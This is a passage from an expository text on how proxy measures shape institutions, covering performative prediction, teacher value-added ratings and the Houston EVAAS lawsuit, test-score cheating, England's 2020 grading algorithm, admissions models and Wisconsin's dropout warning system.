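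People can use a simple measure without value capture. Someone can count steps for three months, ask whether they feel healthier, and then keep the target or drop it. Capture can also happen without people noticing. An academic may still say that understanding is what matters, but judge every article by its citations.

Many people choose to let a measure motivate them, for example by buying a step counter. Nguyen accepts that this is sometimes worthwhile, but argues that people live better when they adjust their values in response to experience. Nguyen was miserable as a rock climber while trying to move up the standard difficulty scale, and happy after switching to elegant climbs. An institution can't make such adjustments for each person, because its measure has to mean the same thing for everybody. The argument is weaker where one standard suits most people, or where people wouldn't have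 reflected on their values even without the measure.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Each of these responses also changes the data. If families fill their attics with unread books, the next training set will include many such homes, and books will predict success less well. Researchers call a prediction *performative* when it influences what it predicts. This can happen without anyone acting strategically, as when an app predicts that a road will be empty and drivers fill it because they chose it for that reason.

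Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would undermine themselves. In the 1950s, other economists showed that a published forecast can still come true as long as the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. The modern theory applies to models that make a prediction about each person. It defines a model's *performative risk* as

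PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

where θ is the model, D(θ) is the data that result from using it, and Risk is the model's average error on those data. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed. If they aren't, a developer can lower the error by *learning*, which means fitting the existing data better, or by *steering*, which means changing the data into something easier to predict.

As an extreme example, suppose an agency supports new tutors in proportion to their predicted chance of success, and this support makes every prediction come true. If the model predicts 50% for everybody, half succeed, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its average squared error is 0.25. A prediction of 90% for everybody would have an error of 0.41 on the existing records. But once the agency used that prediction, nearly all tutors would get good support, 90% would succeed, and the error would fall to 0.09, even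 though the agency had learned nothing new about its tutors.

A prediction of 10% for everybody would also have an error of 0.09, but nine tutors in ten would fail. A low error therefore doesn't show that a model helps the agency meet its goal. Calibration doesn't guarantee a low error either. The 50% model is calibrated, but it has the highest error of any model that makes the same prediction for everybody. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that this can happen even under a much stricter form of calibration.

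Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. If the data don't change too much when the model does, and certain other mathematical conditions hold, repeated retraining settles on a *stable* model, one that fits the data it produces better than any alternative would. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give developers a reason to try another. In the tutoring example, every prediction from 0% to 100% is stable, including the one that makes everybody fail.

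### When incentives on imperfect measures work

Supporters of performance pay can object that no measure is perfect and that employers who reward imperfect ones often get more real work. The models are consistent with this and predict when it should happen.

How people respond depends partly on how easily they can replace real work with tricks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a pupil whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of study adds 2 points to each. An hour spent cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour spent copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the two count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of either trick adds 1.5. Study raises the grade most whenever the test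 counts for between one third and two thirds of it.

To match an hour of study, the pupil would need 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 1⅓ hours in all. If each trick added 5 points an hour, 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 hours would be enough, and the pupil would never study, whatever the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a rule can lead someone to spend all their effort on a desired activity if and only if no mix of other activities could produce the same effect on every measured feature with less effort. If any rule that rewards higher scores can do this, a simple weighted sum can too.

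Adding measures can therefore help even if people can game each of them separately, as long as real work improves them all. But the evaluator has to know roughly how much each trick raises the measures, and people have to understand the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who don't fully understand the rule.

The multitask model supplies another condition. When the worker still does some of both tasks, and noise in the measure isn't a concern, the best bonus rate is

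B₂ − B₁ × d

where B₂ is the value of an extra hour of measured work, B₁ is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and d is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. Suppose B₂ is 3 and B₁ is 4. If each extra hour of drill displaces half an hour of explaining, the best rate is 3 − 2 = 1, so a bonus helps. If it displaces a full hour, the result is −1, and any bonus does harm. The two tasks can also support each other. If preparing drills made explaining easier, so that each hour of drill led to an extra quarter of an hour of explaining, d would be −0.25 and the best rate would rise to 4.

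An employer can sometimes create these conditions. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone on a steadier wage. They also note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully. For heart transplants, Anagnostides and colleagues suggest random audits, with a penalty if a board finds that a device had no clinical justification. They warn, however, that badly designed audits could also have side effects. An employer who wants to know whether a bonus works has to look at the unmeasured task too. In the tutoring example, the measured work rose from 5 hours to 12 while the value of the tutoring fell to zero.

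## Teaching quality measured by test-score growth

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 American states and Washington DC overhauled how they rated teachers, largely because the federal government rewarded states that did. Under the older systems, principals visited classrooms occasionally and passed nearly everyone. Most of the new ones also counted the growth in pupils' test scores. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) estimates that these evaluations cost roughly $2 billion a year. The reforms tried an imperfect measure on a very large scale, since the multitask model predicts that rewarding test-score growth can lead teachers to neglect work that the tests don't cover.

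### How a value-added model credits teachers

Raw test scores mostly reward teachers for having pupils who were already ahead. A value-added model compares each pupil's score with the score that pupil could have been expected to get, and credits the difference to the teacher. EVAAS, which the software company SAS sells to districts across the United States, contains two such models. *Measurement and Fairness* sets out the one for subjects with a test every year. Without the labels for subject, grade and year, its equation for a pupil's score is

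yᵢ = μ + Σ wᵢₜ τᵢₜ

Here μ is the average score for that grade in the state or district, τᵢₜ is the effect of teacher t on pupil i, and wᵢₜ is teacher t's share of the pupil's lessons in the subject. The sum covers the pupil's current and earlier teachers. The score on the test paper is yᵢ plus a random error.

Suppose the fifth-grade average in mathematics is 500, and a pupil's fourth-grade teacher had an effect of 6 points. This year one teacher gives three quarters of the lessons and has an effect of 8, and another gives the rest and has an effect of −4. The equation gives 500 + 6 + (0.75 × 8) + (0.25 × −4) = 511. The fourth-grade teacher's effect counts in full because the equation assumes it does not fade.

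A second equation defines the effectiveness of teacher t as the average plus that teacher's effects on all of his or her pupils:

qₜ = μ + Σ τᵢₜ

Nobody observes the effects, so the software has to work backwards from the scores. It estimates all the teachers together, but the logic for one of them is roughly this:

1. Take each pupil's score and subtract the grade average.
2. Subtract the part that the estimated effects of earlier teachers account for.
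3. Average what remains over the class. Suppose this comes to 8 points.
4. Move the result towards zero, because some of the 8 points are probably luck.

In the last step, according to SAS's documentation, the model treats each teacher as average "until the weight of evidence pulls him or her above or below". Suppose teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, and individual pupils' scores vary by 20 points for reasons unrelated to the teacher. In a class of 25, the luck in the class average has a variance of 20²/25 = 16, the same as the variance of the true effects. To correct for the regression effect, the model therefore credits the teacher with half of the 8 points. The share is larger when the model has results from several classes.

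The equation for a pupil's score has terms only for teachers. A pupil's long-standing advantage causes limited error, since it raised last year's score as well. But if several pupils start private lessons this year, or lose sleep because their families have moved into a shelter, the model attributes the resulting change in their scores to their teacher.

Value-added scores can also change sharply from year to year or conflict with other evaluations. *Measurement and Fairness* retells two cases from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Sarah Wysocki got a low score despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents. With so many teachers rated, a few such cases would occur by chance, so they don't show how unstable a typical score is, but they do show the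 risk of acting on a single year's result.

### Houston's five ratings

Houston's school district began using EVAAS to evaluate teachers in 2011–12. The local teachers' union and nine teachers later sued. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the evidence.

The district used the EVAAS score divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, and sorted the resulting index into five ratings.

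| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| From 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| From −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| From −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Dividing the estimate by its standard error produces an index of how sure one can be that a teacher differs from the average, rather than how much the teacher differs. Suppose two teachers' estimated effects are both 3 points below average, with standard errors of 2 points and 1.2 points. Their indexes are −1.5 and −2.5, so one is labelled "below" and the other "well below", which wrongly suggests that the second teacher's estimated effect is worse.

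The cut-offs also separate teachers with nearly identical scores. An index of −2.01 is "well below", while −1.99 is only "below". With a standard error of 2 points, the two estimates are 4.02 and 3.98 points below average. Jesse Rothstein, an economist who served as the teachers' expert, told the court that there was "no meaningful difference" between them. If the errors are normally distributed, chance alone will put about one truly average teacher in 44 below −2 in any given year.

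Student performance made up 50% of the overall appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15. But the value-added score had more influence than those weights alone would give it, because in 2012 the district added low value-added growth to its official reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective based on their value-added scores. The school board tracked progress, and the district judged principals partly on whether it met the goal. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of these teachers left, well below the 85% needed to meet the goal.

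Classroom observation could have been an independent check on the scores. The teachers alleged that the district pressed supervisors to align their observation ratings with EVAAS. The district denied having such a policy, and the court found enough evidence on both sides to call it a genuine dispute. If the allegation was true, agreement between the two measures would not have confirmed the scores, because supervisors had been pressed to produce it.

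### What the teachers could and could not challenge

SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it to the teachers or the district. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. It conceded that no teacher could reproduce a score from the information available, and the teachers' expert failed to reproduce one even with much greater access to the code.

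Correcting a known mistake was hardly easier. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everybody else's results, because the model compares teachers with one another and carries each teacher's estimated effect into the expected scores of later ones. For example, suppose an average covers 100 classes of equal size, and one class's results should be 20 points higher. Correcting them raises the average by 0.2 points, so every other class falls by 0.2 relative to it. That is five times the gap between the two teachers with indexes of −2.01 and −1.99. The court called this the system's "house-of-cards fragility", which meant that no teacher could verify one score without data on all of them.

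The teachers mainly argued that the district denied them due process, because people facing dismissal must be able to show that the case against them contains an error. The court relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a drug test and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples had been destroyed. It refused the district's request to throw the claim out, which left the claim open for trial, but it did not make a final ruling that the district had broken the law.

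The teachers also claimed that EVAAS had no rational connection with the goal of employing effective teachers. They argued that it was volatile, conflicted with other measures and penalised teachers of certain kinds of class. The district won on this claim because the constitutional test allows a government to use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". A judge in a similar case in Tennessee had suggested that rating teachers by whether the local baseball team had a winning season, for example, would fail that test. A measure can pass the test and still be a poor guide to teaching, so the ruling does little to establish whether EVAAS is valid. The court also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection.

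In a footnote to the opinion, the court distinguishes between a score that properly working software computed from the right data and a score that measures a teacher's effectiveness. The surviving claim concerned only the first kind of accuracy. Publishing the code could have let Houston's teachers catch a misplaced decimal point or another teacher's pupils on their list, but even a perfectly computed score would have used test-score growth as the only measure of good teaching.

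The two sides settled in October 2017. The district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as grounds for dismissal, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. Under that wording, the district could still use test scores that teachers could verify. It had ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

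### Ratings and pay in Houston and Texas since 2025

Houston has since gone back to using test-score growth to evaluate teachers, in a different form. The state took over the Houston Independent School District (Houston ISD) in 2023 and appointed a new superintendent, Mike Miles. The district's evaluation rules for 2025–26 base 45% of a teacher's rating on classroom observations, 35% on student outcomes, 15% on planning and professionalism, and 5% on the school's collective results (Houston ISD, 2025).

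Student outcomes for teachers of mathematics, reading and science in the second to eighth grades are based on counts of pupils. One is the percentage who make at least 1.4 times the growth expected in the second half of the year. This measure is easier to understand than EVAAS, but it rewards moving pupils past a threshold. Raising a pupil from 1.3 to 1.4 times the expected growth increases the percentage, but raising one from 0.2 to 1.2 does not.

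The district then ranks each teacher against others in the same group. For this count, teachers at the 40th and 91st percentiles both get 13 points, but a teacher at the 92nd gets 16. The problem of the cut-off at −2 therefore remains. The points also still depend on everyone else's data, so teachers who can check their own pupils' results still cannot work out their percentile.

These ratings have determined the pay of returning teachers since the start of the 2026–27 school year, with salaries from $70,000 to $101,000. *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained* describes a target distribution that places 60% of teachers at "Proficient I" or higher, which pays at least $80,000. Houston ISD says the target distribution prevents rating inflation. It also means that if every teacher improved by the same amount, nobody's rating would change. Pay in the first year depends on a single year's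 rating and after that on a two-year average, which should reduce the effect of luck.

According to Houston Landing, teachers' union leaders objected to an earlier version of the plan because they thought that tests measure learning poorly, that observers would mark down lessons built on discussion or projects, and that a fixed distribution would set colleagues against one another. It is too early to know how the pay system affects pupils, and its future is less certain than it was. In December 2026, Menchaca (2026) reported in *Houston ISD board to consider Mike Miles' resignation* that the superintendent who introduced it was leaving.

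Texas also has a statewide scheme, the Teacher Incentive Allotment, which gives districts extra money for teachers who earn one of several designations. The table shows the guidelines in the Texas Education Agency's *HB 2 Implementation* (2025), which also set minimum scores for classroom observations.

| Designation | Intended level among Texas teachers | Pupils who must meet expected growth | State funding per teacher from 2026–27 |
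|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Top 50% | 50% | $3,000–$9,000 |
| Recognized | Top 33% | 55% | $5,000–$15,000 |
| Exemplary | Top 20% | 60% | $9,000–$25,000 |
| Master | Top 5% | 70% | $12,000–$36,000 |

The agency set the growth standards with a value-added model fitted to test results from 2014 to 2019. The standards are fixed in advance, so a teacher doesn't lose a designation when a colleague improves, as can happen with a rating in Houston. Teachers can also qualify through a national certificate, a route Texas kept after a political review (Edison, 2026, *Texas keeps national certification included in teacher pay program*). In June 2026 the governor announced more than $750 million for over 65,000 teachers, or about $11,500 each (Lopez, 2026, *More than 65,000 Texas teachers earn bonus*).

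### Do the scores reflect what teachers do?

The best evidence in favour of value-added models comes from *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013), which linked New York City's school records to federal tax records. The data included 18 million test results for 2.5 million pupils between 1989 and 2009. The study examined whether teachers score highly because they teach well or because they are given pupils who would have improved anyway.

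They defined *forecast bias* as

B = 1 − λ

where λ is the gain that pupils would actually make, for each point of gain the model predicts, if schools assigned them to teachers at random. If a teacher's score promises 10 points and randomly assigned pupils gain 9, then λ is 0.9 and the forecast bias is 10%.

Schools rarely assign pupils at random, so the researchers used changes in staff to test the teachers' scores. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher with a high score leaves a school. If the score reflects teaching, the next group of fourth graders should do worse than the last by about the amount the model predicts. If it only reflects which pupils the teacher was given, the results for the whole grade should barely change, because the school still has the same kinds of pupils. Pupils' results changed almost exactly as predicted, with an estimated forecast bias of 2.6% and an upper limit of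 9.1%.

The result depends on adjusting for what pupils knew beforehand. A model that adjusted only for each pupil's own earlier scores had an estimated bias of 5%, while models without earlier scores had a bias of more than 40%. Once the researchers took earlier scores into account, adjusting for parents' income and similar facts made almost no difference.

A companion paper, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013), followed pupils into adulthood. Those with high-scoring teachers were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or $10,000 per pupil in a class of 25. These long-term gains are hard to explain if high-scoring teachers merely drill pupils for the test.

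In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Rothstein (2017), who had advised the Houston teachers, repeated the analysis with North Carolina data and at first got nearly the same answer. Rothstein then checked pupils' scores from the year before, which their new teachers couldn't have affected. When the average value-added of a grade's teachers rose by one point, the incoming pupils' earlier scores were already 0.144 points higher. Stronger teachers seemed to be arriving at the same time as stronger pupils, which would make the model look better than it is. After adjusting for this and including classes that the original method left out, Rothstein put the forecast bias at about 15%.

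Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in a reply also called *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, argued that the check was faulty. Value-added estimates are calculated from past test scores, so comparing them with past test scores partly compares the data with themselves. When they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the link between value-added and past scores in New York fell from 0.171 to 0.052 and was no longer statistically significant, while the main result hardly changed. They also argued that Rothstein's way of filling in missing teachers' scores creates bias, and that there is no bias in schools with no missing data.

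Their explanation probably accounts for much of the link, but perhaps not all. Rothstein had also found a link in North Carolina using only pupils' race, poverty and similar characteristics, and using test scores twice cannot explain that link. Chetty and colleagues answer that they found no such link in New York.

The evidence on adult outcomes is less settled. When Rothstein added controls for differences between pupils, the estimated long-run benefits shrank by a third to four fifths, depending on the outcome. They were no longer distinguishable from zero in the comparisons based on staff changes. The reply points out that the North Carolina estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects even larger than those in New York. The evidence for lasting benefits therefore comes mainly from New York.

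By the end of the exchange, estimates of how much of the difference in teachers' scores reflects real effects on test results ranged from 86% to 95.7%. Chetty and colleagues rightly say that this range hardly matters for deciding whether a district would gain on average from using the scores, but the scores could still be unfair to individual teachers. Suppose two teachers both have a score of 4, but one raises results by 6 points and the other by 2. Their average gain matches the model's forecast, so forecast bias is zero, yet each score is wrong by 2. If one of them is regularly given hyperactive pupils because he or she is good with them, more years of data will not remove the error.

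Rothstein estimates that the variance of such lasting errors is 10% to 35% of the variance of teachers' true effects, and that the errors would put about a quarter of teachers in the wrong category even in a favourable case. Chetty and colleagues reply that nobody has measured these errors directly, and that they could be larger or smaller than Rothstein thinks.

The two sides also met in Houston, where the district retained Friedman as an expert witness and Rothstein testified for the teachers. Rothstein nevertheless agreed, in a deposition that the court quotes, that there is "pretty good evidence" of a correlation between EVAAS scores and effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising scores on standardised tests. Both sides therefore accepted that the scores contain some information. A district could use them with some confidence to choose a training programme, but deciding whether to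 dismiss a particular teacher requires a level of accuracy that nobody has demonstrated.

The New York records also end in 2009, before most districts tied jobs or pay to the scores. Chetty and colleagues warn that the scores may become less informative once teachers have a reason to raise them.

### What test scores miss

Even a perfect estimate of a teacher's effect on test scores would leave out things teachers do for pupils. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), C. Kirabo Jackson measured some of them in North Carolina. Jackson built an index of behaviour from ninth graders' absences, suspensions, course grades and whether they had to repeat the year, and estimated each teacher's effect on it in the same way as on test scores.

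Teachers' effects on behaviour and on test scores were only weakly correlated, so many teachers who improved one did little for the other. Their effects on behaviour also better predicted whether pupils finished high school. Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-run effects by using both measures as by using test scores alone.

*The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact* (Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov, 2022) links North Carolina's school records to arrests. Teachers differed in how much they affected pupils' chances of later arrest, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. These effects were unrelated to the teachers' effects on test scores, but teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also reduced later arrests.

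These findings are compatible with the New York results. A teacher who raises test scores may well raise earnings, and a different teacher may keep pupils in school and out of jail. A district that ranks both on test growth misses what the second teacher does well. If the two abilities were unrelated, the teachers it dismissed for low test growth would be, on average, as good as their colleagues at keeping pupils in school and out of jail. Test scores would rise, but the district would lose some teachers who were excellent at this other part of the job, and its records would not show the loss.

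Adding behaviour to the rating may not fix the problem, because absences and suspensions are also proxies, and schools control some of them. A teacher can reduce suspensions by calming a class or by not reporting a fight. The teachers Jackson studied had no bonuses tied to these measures.

### What happened when states used the ratings

In a 2025 journal article, Bleiberg and colleagues tested whether the national reforms helped pupils. States introduced the reforms in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in results in states that had introduced them with changes in states that had not. They used district test results from 2009 to 2018 and survey data on high school graduation and college enrolment.

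They found no effect on average, and their unusually precise estimates rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.009 in English, and gains of 1 percentage point in graduation or college enrolment. Earlier simulations had predicted gains of roughly 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations if schools dismissed the 10% to 20% of new teachers with the lowest value-added. States with more rigorous designs, measured by an index of ten recommended features, did no better.

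One reason is that few schools acted on the ratings as the reformers had intended. Nationally, principals rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory, and dismissals for poor performance were rare. States that linked ratings to pay often offered bonuses of a few hundred to a thousand dollars, which most teachers received. Teachers meanwhile reported less job satisfaction, autonomy and security, and got no general pay rise to make up for it.

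Test scores would stay unchanged under a bad measure or under a good measure that nobody uses, so this null result does not prove that the proxy did harm. It is also evidence against one kind of harm. If teachers across the country had moved a lot of effort from untested to tested work, scores should have risen, unless lower morale cancelled out the gain.

The result also does not show that the ratings were harmless. Most of it concerns test scores, so it cannot reveal a decline in writing, curiosity or anything else the tests leave out. Graduation and college enrolment reflect some of these things, but only coarsely. An average over states also does not show what happened to individual teachers. If a district wrongly dismisses a teacher and hires an equally good one, the dismissed teacher is harmed but the district's results stay the same.

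Washington DC used its ratings much more forcefully. Its IMPACT system, which began in 2009, combined classroom observations with value-added scores for teachers of tested subjects. The city dismissed teachers with the lowest rating at once and those with the next lowest after two years, and it paid bonuses of up to $25,000 to the best. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2015) compared teachers just below the cut-off for a dismissal warning with those just above it. Such teachers are nearly identical, like the pair at −2.01 and −1.99 in Houston, so later differences between them probably come from the warning. Teachers with a warning were 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, and those who stayed raised their next rating by 0.27 standard deviations.

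A higher rating could mean better teaching or only a better performance for the observer. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2016) gives more direct evidence that pupils benefited. When low-rated teachers left, test scores in their grade rose by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. These gains are much larger than any effect the national study could have missed, though they apply only to grades that lost a low-rated teacher. The city also had to find better replacements, which a poorer or more remote district might not manage. Bleiberg and colleagues also found gains in a few states and districts that experts had singled out as successes, but the experts chose them after the fact, so some may have been lucky.

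### Cheating

Some teachers and principals raised scores by falsifying them. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for this in Chicago's elementary schools by combining two signs. The first was a jump in a class's scores one year followed by a fall the next, since real learning should mostly last. The second was an improbable pattern of answers, such as a run of identical correct answers to hard questions from pupils who had missed easier ones. They estimated that staff cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year, and that cheating became more common with even modest increases in the incentives to raise scores. Their method detects only clumsy cheating, so the true figure could be higher.

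School staff in Atlanta had worked under test-score targets for years. In 2011, state investigators reported finding cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and named 178 teachers and principals. Some had met to erase pupils' wrong answers and fill in the right ones. A jury convicted 11 former employees of racketeering in 2015. Atlanta was an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of how common cheating is elsewhere.

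When a teacher inflates pupils' scores, a value-added model gives the pupils' next teacher a lower rating. Suppose pupils normally gain 20 points between fourth and fifth grade. A fourth-grade teacher changes the answers of pupils who scored 480 so that the records show 500. The fifth-grade teacher then raises them to 500, a normal year's progress, but the records show no growth. The model credits the fourth-grade teacher with the extra 20 points and rates the fifth-grade teacher far below average. To prove the rating wrong, the fifth-grade teacher would need the previous year's answer sheets.

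## Student merit and learning measured by grades and predictions

Schools and universities also use proxies to judge students. When a proxy is misleading, a student can lose a university place, or extra help can go to the wrong person. The table lists five cases, two of which are about admissions.

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades in 2020 | Recognise what each student has achieved | The grade the student would have got in a cancelled exam | Predict each school's spread of grades accurately, and keep national results steady |
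| Admissions at St George's medical school | Choose people who will make good doctors | Past selectors' decisions | Agree with the selectors |
| Admissions by predicted grades | Choose students who will thrive | First-year grades | Predict those grades accurately |
| Dropout warnings in Wisconsin | Help more students finish school | Risk of not graduating on time | Predict graduation accurately |
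| AI tutoring | Learning | Success during practice | Get more practice problems right |

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic, including A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to choose between applicants. The regulator, Ofqual, had to arrange grades without exams. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explicitly makes predicted exam results the proxy, stating that students should get the grades they would most likely have achieved.

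Teachers sent in a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Their grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A or A* (the top grade) from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Research suggested that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, so for most classes Ofqual used only the ranking. Its report works through an example of a school with 35 students in one subject:

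1. The school had 89 earlier results in the subject, from 2017 to 2019, and 42.7% of them were a B or better.
2. National data link A-level grades to students' results in GCSEs, the exams they take at 16. Going by those data, 38.3% of the earlier students and 43.7% of the 2020 students should get at least a B, so the 2020 group looked stronger.
3. Ofqual had GCSE results for only 89% of the 2020 group, so it applied 89% of the difference. The prediction for the school was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%.
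4. That is about 17 of the 35 students. The same calculation gave eight students an A or A*, so those ranked 9th to 17th got a B and the student ranked 18th got a C.
5. Exam boards then adjusted the boundaries between grades so that results across the country matched a national prediction for the subject.

The teacher's grade for the student ranked 18th did not affect that student's final grade. The student ranked last failed, mainly because four of the school's 89 earlier students had failed.

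An outstanding student could do little to raise the grades predicted for a school with weak past results. Suppose nobody at a school has had an A* in three years. Its 30 students resemble earlier ones, except that one is in the top tenth of A-level students by GCSE results. In the subject Ofqual uses as an example, 36% of such students get an A*, so this student adds about 0.36 of an A* to the school's prediction, which rounds down to none. Unless the national adjustment helps, the student can get no higher than an A.

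The education minister had directed Ofqual to keep the national distribution of grades steady as far as possible. A sudden rise in grades would also have been unfair to students who took exams in 2019 or would take them in 2021, because universities and employers compare students from different years. Using teachers' grades unchanged would have penalised students whose teachers had graded cautiously. Ofqual recognised that grading many students too low would have "far more significant consequences" than grading them too high. It gave students the benefit of the doubt in several smaller decisions, but still put overall standards first.

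The calculated grade was lower than the teacher's for 39.1% of A-level entries, or about 281,000 grades, and higher for 2.2%. Many of the students whose grades were lowered would also have fallen short of their teacher's grade in a real exam, because their teachers had been optimistic, but nobody can tell which of them would have done better than their calculated grade.

Students at improving schools were especially likely to lose out. Ofqual considered extending each school's recent trend, but found that only 0.8% of schools had beaten the average national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. Ignoring trends therefore made sense for predicting schools' results in general, but it gave no credit to students at the few schools that were improving.

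Students in small classes did better. Past results are a poor guide to how a handful of students will do, so Ofqual gave students in the smallest classes their teachers' grades and gave those grades some weight in slightly larger classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 13.3 percentage points from 2019 in German, which few students take at any one school, but by only 0.5 points in psychology, where classes are larger. Across all subjects, the share rose by 4.7 points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Private schools probably had more small classes, though such gaps also vary from year to year.

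Ofqual had tested its method on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade at schools with at least ten entries. The test assumed that teachers' rankings would be correct, so the real accuracy was probably lower. An error of one grade can also decide whether a student gets a university place. Ofqual found that examiners' marking of ordinary exams leads to the wrong grade about as often, though those errors are at least made in judging the student's own work.

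Students received their grades on 13 August, and many protested. Four days later Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades. Its chair, Roger Taylor, said the approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students were then given the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one. At least 37.7% of A-level entries therefore received an A or A*.

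The method largely met its own objective, as the share of A and A* grades rose by only 2.4 percentage points. But people expect a grade to reflect what a student has done, and under this method two years of a student's work could affect only their place in the ranking. Better predictions of each school's results would not have changed that.

### Admissions by imitation and by prediction

St George's Hospital Medical School in London once used a program to help choose its students. The program was based on the school's earlier admissions decisions and, as Coston recounts, learned to screen out women and members of racial minorities. The school stopped using it.

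Suppose a college's selectors admitted men who scored at least 60 on an entrance test, but women only if they scored at least 70. A model that imitates the selectors perfectly will admit a man who scores 65 and reject a woman with the same score. Training it on more records would not help, because every past decision followed the same rule. Admissions officers could avoid this kind of error by predicting students' grades instead, but doing so introduces other errors.

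Now suppose the college trains a model on first-year grades. If women who scored 75 on the test get the same grades as men who scored 75, nothing in the data would lead the model to rate women lower. It will probably also rate a man and a woman who scored 65 equally, but this is a guess because the college has never admitted a woman with that score and so has no grades to check it against.

The new model makes mistakes unrelated to the selectors' prejudice. Some students get low grades in their first year because they have a job to pay the rent, because their school didn't teach what other students already know, or because they choose harder courses. They may well catch up by graduation, but a model that predicts first-year grades accurately will rank applicants like them near the bottom. For a medical school, first-year grades are probably also a weak guide to how well somebody will treat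 patients.

The college can detect the selectors' rule at once by comparing admission rates for men and women with the same test score. To find out whether first-year grades are a good target, it has to follow students for years and admit some whom the model ranks low. Coston mentions employment after graduation as another possible proxy for success, but employment takes longer to observe and depends partly on family connections and the job market.

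Coston's own test, which can be run sooner, checks whether an admissions model predicts acceptable outcomes, such as grades, better than it predicts applicants' race or sex. In one admissions example, a model passed for sex but not for race. That result justifies a closer look but does not prove that the model selects by race, because a sound model can also fail the test. A pass would not show that grades were the right outcome to predict, either.

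### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Admissions officers use predictions to decide whom to accept, and schools use them to decide whom to help. By 2015, more than half of American public schools had an "early warning system" for students at risk of dropping out. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined a system that Wisconsin launched in 2012.

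The system estimates the chance that a student in the fifth to eighth grade will graduate from high school on time, using more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, family income, race and school size. It labels about 11% of students as high risk and 6% as moderate risk. School counsellors mainly use the labels to decide which new ninth graders to look at first. The state recommends, but doesn't require, that they start with the high-risk group, and what they do for those students varies by school.

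The eighth-grade predictions were good, with an AUC of 0.80. Among about 215,000 students with known outcomes, nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

However, its scores did not mean the same thing for students of different races. In groups with an 80% graduation rate, White students had a score of about 0.35 and other students about 0.6. A lower score means a higher predicted risk, so a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach White students before students of other races who were equally at risk.

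To find out whether the high-risk label helped students, Perdomo and colleagues compared those who narrowly received it with those who narrowly missed it, the same method used in the study of dismissal warnings in Washington DC. They included only districts whose staff logged in to the system at least once a year. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. For a moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one, they estimated a gain of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

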